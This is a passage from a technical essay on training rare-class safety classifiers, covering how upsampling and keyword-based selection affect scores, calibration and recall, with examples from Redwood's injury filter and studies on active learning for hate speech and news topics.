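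### What the worked example leaves out

The figure of 17% assumes that the team repeated every positive exactly five times and that the model fits the training data well. In an appendix, Ziegler and colleagues report repeating positives 3 to 5 times. With a factor of three, a score of 0.5 corresponds to 25%.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried including the small sets of handwritten adversarial examples 3 to 5 times more often, so a single injurious example could appear up to 25 times in training. This extra repetition needs no correction, because it applied to harmless and injurious examples alike and so did not change the odds within those sets. They reported that its effect on performance seemed close to zero. Training on "Unsure" labels as injuries, however, changed what counted as a positive, and no factor based on class proportions can reverse that.

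Drawing positives and negatives from different places causes another problem. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy people from the whole US population. Besides having cancer, the patients have sought medical care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, so a model trained on these data partly learns to recognise people who go to hospital.

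A developer repeats this mistake by taking positives from a keyword search and negatives from random text. The ratio a/b is then high for texts that contain the keywords and zero for texts that don't, so no single factor can correct the odds. King and Zeng suggest taking the healthy group from people who had the same test but didn't have the disease, which gives valid results for people who take such tests. Similarly, a developer can label everything the rule selects and keep the harmless results as negatives, as Redwood did with its initial stories.

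Contractors handwrote Redwood's adversarial examples by looking for injuries that the classifier missed, so the examples were selected by both label and text. Dividing the odds by five is therefore only an approximation for classifiers trained on them.

### When the scale of the scores matters

Dividing the odds by a constant changes the scores but not their order. If a filter rejects everything above 0.5 on the uncorrected scale, a developer can get the same rejections by correcting the scores and lowering the threshold to one in six.

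Elkan shows that if correct decisions carry no penalty, the best choice is to reject a text when its chance of being positive is above F/(F+M), where F is the penalty for rejecting a harmless text and M is the penalty for letting a positive through. If missing an injury is five times as bad as rejecting a harmless text, the threshold is one in six. For an ideal classifier, upsampling positives by five and rejecting above 0.5 is equivalent to leaving the data alone and treating a miss as five times as bad. Elkan recommends leaving the data alone and choosing the threshold afterwards. He bases this on an analysis of simple Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, on which rebalancing has little effect, and it may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

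Redwood chose its thresholds afterwards. Contractors compared between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered completions for each prompt, and the team used their preferences to estimate how each possible threshold would affect quality. It chose the lowest threshold at which it could be 95% confident that readers would prefer the filtered text at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss. For the final classifier this was 0.0018. If that were a calibrated probability, it would imply that a missed injury is about 550 times as bad as a wrongly rejected snippet. Dividing the odds by five raises the ratio to about 2,800. The team didn't need either ratio to choose the threshold, so the inflated scores did no harm here.

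Ziegler and colleagues also wondered whether they were training the classifier on the wrong objective. Raising an injurious snippet's score from 50% to 100% reduces the logarithmic loss as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, although only the smaller rise matters if the threshold is 2%. They tried several loss functions that put more emphasis on the threshold, but the resulting classifiers behaved very similarly.

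Inflated scores do cause errors when people read them as probabilities, for example by adding them up to estimate the number of injuries in a large archive. In the fight-scene example, upsampling by a factor of five raises the score of a fight from 30% to 68% and that of other scenes from 1% to 4.8%. The average score over natural text is then 8%, more than three times the true prevalence.

What a fixed threshold means also depends on the scale of the scores. If the factor was five, the limit of 0.05 for submitting adversarial examples corresponds to a real chance of about 1%, and uncertainty sampling, which favours scores near 0.5, would pick texts with a real chance near 17%. These figures would have shifted if the team had changed the factor between versions. A threshold chosen on other data is reliable only if those data resemble the text that the filter will receive.

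### Why keyword selection can still do harm

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, derives a stronger form of the argument that keyword selection does not change the odds, and credits the original analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Suppose a text has a true chance p of being injurious and the classifier gives it a score q. The expected logarithmic loss is −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q), which is lowest when q equals p. This is true of each text separately, so the best possible scores are the same whichever texts a rule over-represents.

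The argument requires a well-specified model, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives every text its true probability of being harmful. For a large set of such problems, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary training on the selected data converges to the best predictor for the natural distribution as the data grow, and that no other method has a better convergence rate in the worst case.

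If no setting of the model's parameters is right for every text, training finds the one that fits the training texts best on average. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that this can differ drastically from the best model for the distribution of interest. Suppose that 100 natural snippets contain the word "sliced". Eighty are set in kitchens and include two injuries, and 20 are fights and include 15 injuries, so 17% are injurious overall. A rule that requires a weapon and excludes food selects only the fights, of which 75% are injurious. A model that registers only the word "sliced" will learn a score of 0.75 from the selected snippets and also give that score to snippets about people cutting bread.

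Selection changes the chance of injury given the one feature the model uses, because the rule selected on other features that the model doesn't use, but the chance given the complete text stays the same. DeBERTa can certainly distinguish bread from a sword, but it may miss subtler differences between the selected texts and the rest, and its scores would then average over those differences in the same way.

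*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that the best remedy for a misspecified model, given enough data, is to weight each example by the ratio of its text's frequency in the natural distribution to its frequency in the selected one. In the fight-scene example, each fight gets a weight of 0.16 (5/31) and each other scene a weight of 1.38 (95/69). Injuries then make up only 2.45% of the total weight again, which gives up part of what the team gained by enriching the data. The developer also has to know how likely each text was to be selected, which is difficult when a collection of improvised rules chose the texts.

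A flexible model trained on a limited number of examples can still depend too much on the words used to select them. Suppose 1% of natural snippets are injurious, and a keyword rule matches one in five of these. One in ten of the snippets the rule selects is injurious. A team labels 500 snippets from the rule and 500 at random. It finds about 55 injuries, of which only about four lack the rule's words, whereas in natural text four out of five do. The classifier can detect nearly all the training injuries by relying on those words, and missing the other four adds little to its training error. Texts with those words are more likely to be injurious, but a filter that depends on them will miss most injuries in use.

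If the team labels only the texts the rule selects, the rule's words appear in both the positives and the negatives and no longer separate them. The classifier then has no labelled examples without those words, so its scores for such texts are extrapolations.

### Stabbings and implied deaths

Suppose a generator produces 100,000 snippets with two kinds of injury. Stabbings occur in scenes that name a weapon, and implied deaths occur in scenes that don't. One scene implies a death by describing a nurse who switches off a monitor and opens the window. The rule selects exactly the scenes that name a weapon.

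| Scene | Snippets | Injurious | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a weapon | 4,000 | 1,600 stabbings | 1 |
| Names no weapon | 96,000 | 800 implied deaths | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,400 | |

People label all 4,000 selected snippets correctly, and the classifier learns to recognise stabbings perfectly. Suppose a second team applies the same rule but regards implied deaths as harmless. Its labelled set is identical, because the set contains no implied deaths. Any training method will therefore produce the same classifier for both teams, although only the first team wants the nurse scene rejected.

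Changing the threshold does not solve this. If the classifier's scores for scenes without weapons are unrelated to whether someone dies, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the implied deaths will also reject about 90% of the 95,200 harmless snippets without weapons. Suppose that rejecting a quarter of all harmless text is acceptable, as it was for Redwood's filter. At that threshold, the filter will stop every stabbing but let through about 600 of the 800 implied deaths, for an overall FNR of 25%.

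Reweighting doesn't help either. The usual weight is one divided by the chance of selection, which is zero for an implied death, so the weight is undefined. If the team picked a large weight instead, the set would still contain no implied deaths to apply it to. Upsampling only adds more copies of the stabbings already in the set.

Even a perfectly specified model has this problem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* shows that the error scales as Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training examples, and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information the selected and natural texts carry about each parameter. If a parameter affects only scenes without weapons, the selected texts carry no information about it, so I_S has no inverse and the result gives no guarantee, however many weapon scenes the team labels.

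Statistical methods can correct estimates made with a biased classifier, such as the share of articles on a topic, but Silcock and Löwe note that these methods require every document to have a known, positive chance of being labelled. Keyword search violates that condition because it excludes documents that lack the keywords. Active learning can continue to leave them out, because a classifier that gives them low scores may never select them for labelling.

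Closing the gap requires information from outside the selected set. Labelling a random 5,000 of the 100,000 snippets would provide some, because it would find about 40 implied deaths and give every kind of text some chance of selection. The classifier's underlying language model is another source, since it may already represent a death at a bedside as similar to a death by stabbing.

Redwood's coverage probably never fell to zero in this way. A bedside prompt could enter the set if the original story continued with a stabbing, and the generator might then write a quiet death. Part of the set may also have been chosen at random. The results are consistent with this. The classifier that Ziegler and colleagues trained without adversarial examples rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, as the imaginary filter did, but it missed fewer than one injury in 1,000, while the imaginary filter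 missed one in four. It must have had information about nearly every kind of injury that the generator wrote, either from the labelled snippets or from DeBERTa's pretraining.

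## Experiments on rebalancing labelled data

A team can change how much each labelled text counts in training by repeating the positives, giving errors on them more weight in the loss, or discarding some of the negatives (undersampling). Experiments on these methods show what Redwood could expect from repeating the injury examples it had already found, but not whether enrichment works, because none of the methods adds new ones to the data.

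Redwood's own trials were inconclusive. Ziegler and colleagues mention in a footnote that upsampling injurious snippets improved performance in a preliminary experiment, but the effect was not statistically significant. They don't report its size or which measure they used. They also tried repeating the small adversarial sets, which seemed to have an effect "close to zero", but they dropped this and several other ideas without collecting rigorous data, and they don't name the test they used. Their classifiers missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories, which left hardly any room for improvement, so the same result on adversarial examples would be more informative.

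Upsampling affects some measures and not others, so the choice of test matters. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Recall and F1 also depend on the threshold, and calibration depends on the scores' actual values. If upsampling only multiplies the odds, it will leave ROC AUC unchanged, raise recall and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, and worsen calibration. A higher ROC AUC would mean the classifier had become better at telling the classes apart.

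### A recent test on a safety classifier

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared class proportions in a current type of safety filter. They fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available language model that classes prompts as safe or unsafe, on text from Taiwan. They trained one version on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe. The second version's training set had the same number of unsafe prompts and an equal number of safe ones. The third's was also balanced but left out the unsafe prompts that a language model had generated. The test set contained 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts, and the error counts below are calculated from the published rates. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is another measure of ranking.

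| Training set | Unsafe prompts in training | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts blocked | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 1,168 of 16,267 | 8 | 1 | 0.970 |
| Balanced | 1,168 of 2,336 | 5 | 5 | 0.950 |
| Balanced, no generated prompts | 535 of 1,078 | 3 | 9 | 0.952 |

The version trained on balanced classes caught three more unsafe prompts than the unbalanced version and blocked four more safe ones. Lowering the unbalanced version's threshold might have done the same. The unbalanced version's better AUPRC suggests that the 13,900 or so discarded safe prompts held some useful information, but the balanced version may also have trained for fewer steps. The differences are only three or four prompts, so a slightly different test set could reverse the result.

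Chu and colleagues attribute the unbalanced version's low FPR to training data that resemble real use. This is doubtful, because they created the 7.18% share of unsafe prompts themselves, in line with the rate in another dataset of chatbot prompts. They searched 21,012 distinct prompts to a Taiwanese chatbot and found only 48 unsafe ones (0.2%). Most of their unsafe examples came from a bulletin board or from the language model, while the safe ones were texts that automatic tools had rated low in toxicity. The test prompts came from the same pool, so the safe and unsafe ones were probably easier to tell apart than in real traffic.

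### Gains that come from moving the threshold

Giving positives more weight in the loss, which is nearly equivalent to repeating them, often raises the F1 of text classifiers. In *CoGate-LSTM* (2025), the language model BERT reached an F1 of 77.4% on toxic comments with ordinary training and 81.2% when toxic comments had a weight of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The share of comments it labelled entirely correctly fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. In theory, a ninefold weight multiplies the predicted odds that a comment is toxic by nine, so an ideal classifier trained without weights would make the same decisions with its threshold lowered to 0.1. The gain in F1 is therefore not evidence that BERT got better at recognising toxic comments.

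van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested whether moving the threshold is enough. They used logistic regression to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, with data on 2,695 women for training and 674 for testing. About a fifth of the tumours were malignant. They trained on the original data and on three balanced versions, which they made by undersampling, by upsampling, and by SMOTE, a method that creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones.

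At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data detected 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. Balancing the data raised the share of malignant tumours detected to around 70% and lowered the share of benign ones correctly classified to around 76%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect.

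In simulations with a prevalence of 1%, the uncorrected models had a median recall of zero at a threshold of 0.5, although they ranked cases as well as the balanced models. The classifier of Varadarajan and colleagues that never predicted dissonance may therefore have learned something about it despite an F1 of zero. Lowering the threshold would have been an easy way to check.

A classifier trained with class weights may still benefit from threshold tuning. *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) describes classifiers for polarising posts, trained with weights as high as 48 for the rarest labels. Tuning a separate threshold for each label after training raised macro F1 (F1 averaged over classes) by 0.9 to 6 points over a threshold of 0.5.

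Tuning the classification threshold helps more on some datasets than on others. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) covers 45 classification tasks. Tuning added 0.12 to F1 on average when there were 15 to 40 negatives for each positive, but only 0.045 beyond 100 to one, and it slightly reduced F1 below five to one. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, gained nothing on a fraud dataset but 0.10 across all the tasks, so a team that tested only the fraud data would have wrongly concluded that tuning doesn't help them.

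Redwood chose its thresholds after training, so it could already get any gain that came only from moving the threshold. Upsampling could help only by improving how the classifier ranked examples.

### Effects on ranking

For upsampling, Ziegler and colleagues cite an older study of image classifiers, *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017). Buda, Maki and Mazurowski removed images from some classes of three standard datasets and compared ways of compensating. Upsampling gave the best ROC AUC in almost every case on two of the datasets: handwritten digits, where the common classes had up to 5,000 times as many images as the rare ones, and small colour photographs, where the ratio was up to 50. Upsampling repeats existing images and adds no new ones, so the class proportions themselves must have hindered learning. It gives each class an equal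 influence on how training adjusts the network, and Buda and colleagues also found that it made training more stable.

The advantage disappeared on ImageNet, a harder dataset with 1,000 classes. When 900 of the classes had ten images each, ROC AUC averaged 90.4 out of 100 without rebalancing and 88.3 with upsampling. Buda and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be random, although the network trained without rebalancing scored higher in all three runs.

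Their networks also started from random parameters. A pretrained language model already represents much of what it needs to recognise a rare class, so it may benefit less from balancing. In *Addressing Data Imbalance in Transformer-Based Multi-Label Emotion Detection with Weighted Loss* (2025), weighting the loss raised average F1 from 0.71 to 0.72 for BERT and from 0.70 to 0.74 for another language model, BART. A third, RoBERTa, stayed at 0.73, which the paper attributes to its better pretraining. F1 depends on both how well a model ranks examples and where the threshold is set, so these gains could come from either.

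The best recent evidence on ranking comes from medicine. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) collected ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with prevalences between 1.85% and 35%. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class proportions. Upsampling to equal classes changed ROC AUC by −0.002, undersampling by −0.004 and SMOTE by −0.01. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites another study, with 1,566 models and four health databases, in which upsampling and undersampling generally didn't improve results either.

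Those models mostly use measurements such as age and blood pressure, and many are far simpler than DeBERTa. Their results are still a reason to expect little from upsampling, and Redwood's non-significant result doesn't change that.

### Effects on calibration

Experiments on calibration agree much better with the theory. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the calibration intercept, the constant that has to be added to a model's predicted log-odds to make its scores right on average. A negative value means the scores are too high. Balancing the classes should multiply the predicted odds by the original ratio of negatives to positives, so the intercept should be minus the logarithm of that ratio.

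| Data | Share of positives | Intercept in theory | Measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.4 | −1.3 to −1.5 |

The simulation figures are medians over 2,000 runs for each setting. Refitting only the intercept on the original data brought the medians to between −0.07 and 0.03. Upsampling and SMOTE also made some scores too extreme in both directions, which refitting the intercept cannot correct.

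Because of this miscalibration, the balanced tumour models would have done more harm than good if doctors had referred every woman who scored above 0.3 for surgery, by a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against missed cancers. Andersen and colleagues also found that balancing generally worsened calibration. They cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the problem in several kinds of machine learning model. Recalibration worked better in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), which tested ensembles of decision trees on five datasets. There, recalibration reduced calibration error by up to 66% and lowered AUC by only 0.002.

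*Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) reports a contrary result for classifiers that look for anomalies in computer logs. Without any correction, the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers was 0.996. Weighting the classes lowered this to 0.718 and also reduced the calibration error, while repeating or discarding examples helped only a little. The theory assumes that a classifier starts out well calibrated, but many neural networks don't. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which models like BERT were overconfident. If a network gives missed anomalies scores near zero, a method that raises those scores can improve calibration because its upward bias offsets the network's overconfidence.

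Much of the research on balancing can't help settle this because it doesn't measure calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found no calibration measure in any of the 71 empirical studies it collected.

### How weights lose their effect

In a large neural network, the effect of weighting can also depend on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to one. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of test images that a network classified as dogs no longer depended on the weights. Networks with different weights gave the same label to 82% of the test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in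 their random starting point.

Their explanation starts with simple models, which can't fit every example and so must make some errors. The weights determine which errors add least to the loss. A large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to choose between errors. It can keep reducing the loss by making its scores more extreme, and the examples nearest the boundary between the classes then account for most of the remaining loss. Earlier work had proved that in simple linear networks, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its position depends on where those examples lie, regardless of how often each one counts. A penalty on large parameters stops the scores from growing without limit and preserves some of the weights' effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the process in *Understanding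 the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and the experiments in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) agreed with the original findings.

Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to wear off. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. Redwood trained its classifiers for one epoch, so upsampling should have kept most of its effect, which fits the inflated scores Shlegeris reported.

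Removing images from one class had a lasting effect, unlike changing the weights. The networks assigned more test images to the intact class, and weighting the loss did not correct this. Byrd and Lipton didn't test text selection, but their result suggests that weighting is a poor substitute for additional distinct examples.

### Memorising repeated positives

Repetition can also lead a classifier to memorise individual positives instead of learning what they have in common. In an experiment from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), researchers fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and measured accuracy on whichever group of comments the classifier handled worst. This accuracy collapsed during training when they upsampled the toxic comments or weighted them more heavily. They believe the network overfitted to a small group within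 the rarer class, because balancing made each of its few examples count far more. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports a similar collapse when researchers balanced the groups instead of the classes. Another possible cause, suggested by Byrd and Lipton's findings, is that the classifier returned to favouring the common class as the balancing lost its effect.

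Buda and colleagues found no overfitting in their image networks trained on upsampled data, because the gap between training and test accuracy did not widen. But they measured accuracy over all classes, and an average can hide failure on one small group. Redwood's test has the same weakness, since the classifier could get worse at detecting a rare kind of injury without visibly changing the total of two or three misses.

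A more extreme failure appears in *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025), which fine-tuned small language models to predict people's health from sources such as wearable-device data. After the researchers upsampled the rarer answers, Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on one task fell from 63.2% to 0.7%. *HealthSLM-Bench* attributes the drop to repetition amplifying noise in the rare classes. But guessing among the few possible answers would score far higher than 0.7%, so the model had probably begun to give the same wrong answer almost every time.

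Redwood trained for only one epoch, but the classifier could still have memorised examples. Upsampling meant it could see the same injurious snippet up to five times in that epoch, or up to 25 times in the trial with repeated adversarial sets. The training method also changed the inputs slightly to mislead the classifier, which may make exact memorisation harder. If the classifier did memorise the adversarial examples, extra copies would have raised their scores without helping it recognise new ones, and the team would have seen an effect close to zero. The effect would also have been close to zero if the classifier had already learned all it could from the first few copies.

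## Experiments on choosing which texts to label

Repeating examples of injuries that labellers have already found cannot show a classifier a new kind of injury. That requires labelling more texts, and a team with a fixed budget has to choose which ones. One common approach starts with texts found partly through keywords and continues with active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the next texts to label. If the keywords missed part of the target class, active learning may find that part, or it may keep selecting texts like those the team already has.

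### A deliberately biased start

Silcock and Löwe tested which of these happens by building initial sets with a known gap. Their harder task was to find hate speech against religious groups in a corpus of social media comments, where it made up 1.34% of the training comments. Each initial set contained 50 comments from outside the target class and 50 that were hate speech against Muslims, the most common target and therefore the group that a keyword search would be most likely to turn up. The sets contained no hate speech against Jews, Christians, Hindus, Buddhists, Mormons, atheists or other religious groups, which were the targets of 240 of the 424 target-class comments in the training data.

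Active learning then ran for ten rounds. In each round, a strategy chose 100 comments, the researchers revealed the labels, and they retrained the classifier on everything labelled so far. The classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, and its final training set had 1,100 comments. The researchers repeated this process 25 times with different random seeds. In each repetition, random sampling and eight active learning strategies started from the same initial set, so they differed only in the comments they selected.

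The easier task used AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four topics. The target class was world news and sport together, which Silcock and Löwe reduced to 1% of the articles. Every positive in the initial set was a world news article, so the first classifier was trained without any positive examples from sport.

### Two ways to pick the next hundred texts

For two classes, least-confidence sampling is the same as the uncertainty sampling that Lewis and Gale proposed in 1994. The classifier scores every unlabelled text, and people label the 100 texts whose scores are closest to 0.5. This works only if the scores are roughly right. Suppose a classifier trained on hate speech against Muslims gives a score of 0.5 to a news report about a mosque and 0.02 to a slur against Jews, because the slur resembles none of its positive examples. Labellers will see the news report but not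 the slur. The next classifier will still have no example of hate speech against Jews, so the slur's score could stay near 0.02 for all ten rounds.

Discriminative active learning (DAL) ignores the scores and looks for texts that are unlike the labelled ones:

1. The program takes each text's representation, which is the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before its final layer.
2. It trains a second, small neural network, called the discriminator, to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones by their representations.
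3. It picks the five unlabelled texts that the discriminator most confidently identifies as unlabelled.
4. It counts those five as labelled, trains a new discriminator and picks five more, until it has 100.
5. People label the 100 texts, and the classifier trains again.

The fourth step stops the program from picking 100 near-copies of one unusual text. This method can select the slur whatever its score, but it can also select any other unusual comment, and most of those are outside the target class.

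### How much of the missing part each strategy found

The table shows average results after the last round. "Omitted" means the part of the target class missing from the initial set, and "included" means the part that supplied the initial set's 50 positives.

| Strategy | Hate speech: recall, omitted | Hate speech: recall, included | Hate speech: F1 | News: recall, omitted | News: recall, included | News: F1 |
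|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 78% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 68% | 0.73 |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 63% | 0.69 |
| DAL | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 76% | 0.63 |
| Class-balanced DAL | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 68% | 0.67 |

The biased start did little harm on the news articles. Classifiers trained with each of the eight active strategies found between 86% and 91% of the sports articles. Random sampling would be expected to select only about five sports articles for labelling, yet the classifier trained on its selection found 56%. DistilRoBERTa presumably represented sport as a distinct subject before it was trained on any labels, so a few examples were enough.

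DAL found 55% of the omitted hate speech, significantly more than any other strategy, while least confidence found 2%, far less than random sampling. Silcock and Löwe's explanation for the low figure is that, much as in the example of the slur, the classifier is confident that hate speech against other religions is not in the target class, so labellers rarely see any.

That explains the difference between 2% and 10% in the least-confidence row, but not why both figures are so low. Least confidence selected 69 target-class comments over the ten rounds, about 27 of them from the omitted groups. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain about 12, eight of them from those groups. Least confidence therefore labelled more positives than random sampling from both the omitted and the included groups, but still produced a worse classifier. It did no better when the initial set was unbiased,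 with positives from every religious group, and found only 5% of the target class. One possible reason is its choice of negatives. If nearly all of them closely resemble hate speech, the classifier may assign very few comments to the class.

DAL selected 101 target-class comments, and 94 of them came from the omitted groups. Those groups made up about 0.8% of the unlabelled comments but 9.4% of DAL's selections, twelve times the share, and DAL used no keywords. Core-Set, another strategy in the experiment, also ignores the classifier's scores. It picks the texts whose representations are farthest from any labelled text, but it recovered no more of the omitted groups than random sampling. Silcock and Löwe cannot explain why DAL did better, so it is hard to predict whether it would do as well on another task.

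Looking for unusual texts can also mean finding fewer positives. On the news articles, DAL found only 83, compared with 219 for least confidence, and it had lower precision and F1. The class-balanced version of DAL is meant to avoid this by taking half of each batch from texts that the classifier already predicts to be positive. On hate speech, only about 10% of those predictions were right. This version had the highest F1 there, though not significantly higher than DAL's, and it recovered less of the omitted hate speech.

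No strategy reached a precision of 0.2 on hate speech. DAL's F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.1, or roughly nine wrongly flagged comments for each correct one. Precision was low partly because a comment counted as hate speech only if every annotator agreed that it targeted a religion. If one annotator disagreed, flagging the comment counted as an error even if it was hateful.

Low precision would be a serious problem for a researcher measuring how common hate speech is, but less so for a safety filter. At a precision of 0.1, the DAL classifier would flag only about 7% of the comments outside the target class, whereas Redwood's classifiers rejected about 30% of random snippets. A developer who could tolerate that rejection rate would lower the threshold and catch more hate speech. It would be most useful for such a developer to compare recall when every classifier rejects the same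 share of harmless text, but the recall figures in the table depend on where each classifier happened to draw its boundary. Comparing the two kinds of hate speech within one classifier partly avoids this problem. Recall for the omitted groups was about as high as for the included one under DAL, a third as high under random sampling and a fifth as high under least confidence.

### What overall recall conceals

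Starting with a biased initial set instead of an unbiased one barely changed the share of all hate speech that the classifiers found. It fell from 35% to 31% with random sampling and from 55% to 54% with DAL, and rose from 5% to 6% with least confidence. A team that checked only overall recall would have concluded that the initial set didn't matter, even though the classifier trained with random sampling from the biased start caught half of the hate speech against Muslims and a sixth of the rest.

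Ein-Dor and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in *Active Learning for BERT* (2020). They started from texts that matched a keyword query and found that active learning then improved recall. Silcock and Löwe point out that this was recall on the whole target class, so the improvement could have come from finding more texts like those the query matched. In the hate speech test set, for example, 47 of the 110 target-class comments attack Muslims. A classifier that found only those 47 would have a recall of 43%, above the 31% for random sampling. Earlier comparisons of this kind also used classes that made up at least 5% to 10% of the texts, so active learning had more positives to find.

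Silcock and Löwe's evidence comes from two datasets, and the bias mattered in only one. They used one small classifier, one budget and English text. Their initial sets are more extreme than a real keyword search would produce, since no search picks out exactly one religion. The omitted groups had only 63 comments in the hate speech test set, only one of them about Mormons, so the researchers report the groups together. They also chose the number of training passes using test results, but only with random sampling, so the choice should not favour any active strategy.

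Redwood probably benefited from a larger initial set, which had more than 1,600 times as many labels and contained 16,600 injuries instead of 50 positives. Its rules may also have covered several kinds of injury. The classifier trained on that set missed only two of the 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories, which suggests that injuries in this generator's fiction were easier to separate from other text than hate speech against religious groups was. But that result depends on a very strict threshold, at which the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, and it doesn't show whether the two missed injuries were of a kind the rules didn't cover.

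### Searching for positives

Active learning can't start without any positives, and Silcock and Löwe supplied 50 to begin with. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, studied how best to use people's time when positives are this hard to get. They worked for AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers keep their ads off objectionable web pages. Depending on the category, between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable. In the most extreme cases, active learning found no positives. Their alternative, guided learning, was to have people look for positives with tools such as a search engine.

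They compared the two approaches on six collections of web pages and newsgroup posts, with between 20 and 200 negatives for each positive. They used logistic regression as the classifier and measured ROC AUC. Guided learning supplied equal numbers of positives and negatives and did far better than uncertainty sampling for the same number of examples. When they removed positives from one collection until only one page in 10,000 was positive, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find any positives within 10,000 labels.

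Searching can cost more per example than labelling, so the researchers also varied the relative price. On the newsgroup posts, the two approaches were about equally good value when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. They reported that, in practice, online workers could supply several hundred objectionable pages at about twice the price of labelling. At the eight-to-one price ratio, starting with search and switching to uncertainty sampling once the gains levelled off reached an AUC above 0.9 at a much lower total cost than either approach alone.

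The newsgroup experiment also showed how uncertainty sampling can miss part of the class. The classifier improved quickly, stalled through many rounds of labelling, and then improved again. Attenberg and Provost tracked where the classifier ranked each positive and found groups of positives among the texts it confidently classified as negative. These groups hardly moved in the ranking until uncertainty sampling had used up the texts with less certain scores. According to Silcock and Löwe, the same two researchers described this problem within rare classes in a 2011 paper and warned that overall measures conceal it. DistilRoBERTa, a pretrained language model, did not prevent the problem on hate speech, even though such a model might recognise similarities that simple word features miss.

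Guided learning resembles enrichment, but this experiment provides little evidence about keyword rules. Attenberg and Provost simulated a search by drawing positives at random from texts that already had labels, so their positives covered the class evenly. They acknowledge that real searches don't do this. In their experience, fixed filters such as lists of phrases are inflexible and so bias the data substantially more than human searchers do. They add that a filter applied to all the data also biases the test set, so testing doesn't reveal the resulting gap. Redwood avoided this last problem by testing on stories that no rule had selected.

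Attenberg and Provost also question why researchers treat the search for initial examples as only a preliminary step. If the search found the first positives at a reasonable price, a team could keep using it. Silcock and Löwe's results suggest one reason to stop, since the same search is likely to keep returning examples from the same part of the class. Attenberg and Provost suggest steering searchers away from positives that the classifier already recognises. Redwood later did something similar by having contractors write descriptions of injuries that its classifier missed.

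*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* reports a more favourable result for search. In simulations that began with no labels, adding text search to the sampling gave the classifier positive examples without making it worse on new texts, particularly when positives were rare. However, texts chosen this way do not give an unbiased estimate of the classifier's performance.

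### Choosing the negatives

Selection also determines which negatives a classifier learns from. Mussmann and colleagues studied this with pairs of Quora questions, where the task is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Only about one in 190,000 possible pairs in their test set was a duplicate. The original dataset's creators had therefore chosen non-duplicates by heuristics, such as picking questions on similar topics, and ended up with almost as many duplicates as non-duplicates.

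Models trained on this dataset reached an F1 of up to 80% on test pairs chosen in the same way. On all possible pairs, their average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve, was at most 2.4%. For example, one model confidently matched a question about overcoming seasonal affective disorder with one about the problems of puberty. Such pairs should be easy to reject, but the training data contained few pairs of unrelated questions because the heuristics had selected similar ones.

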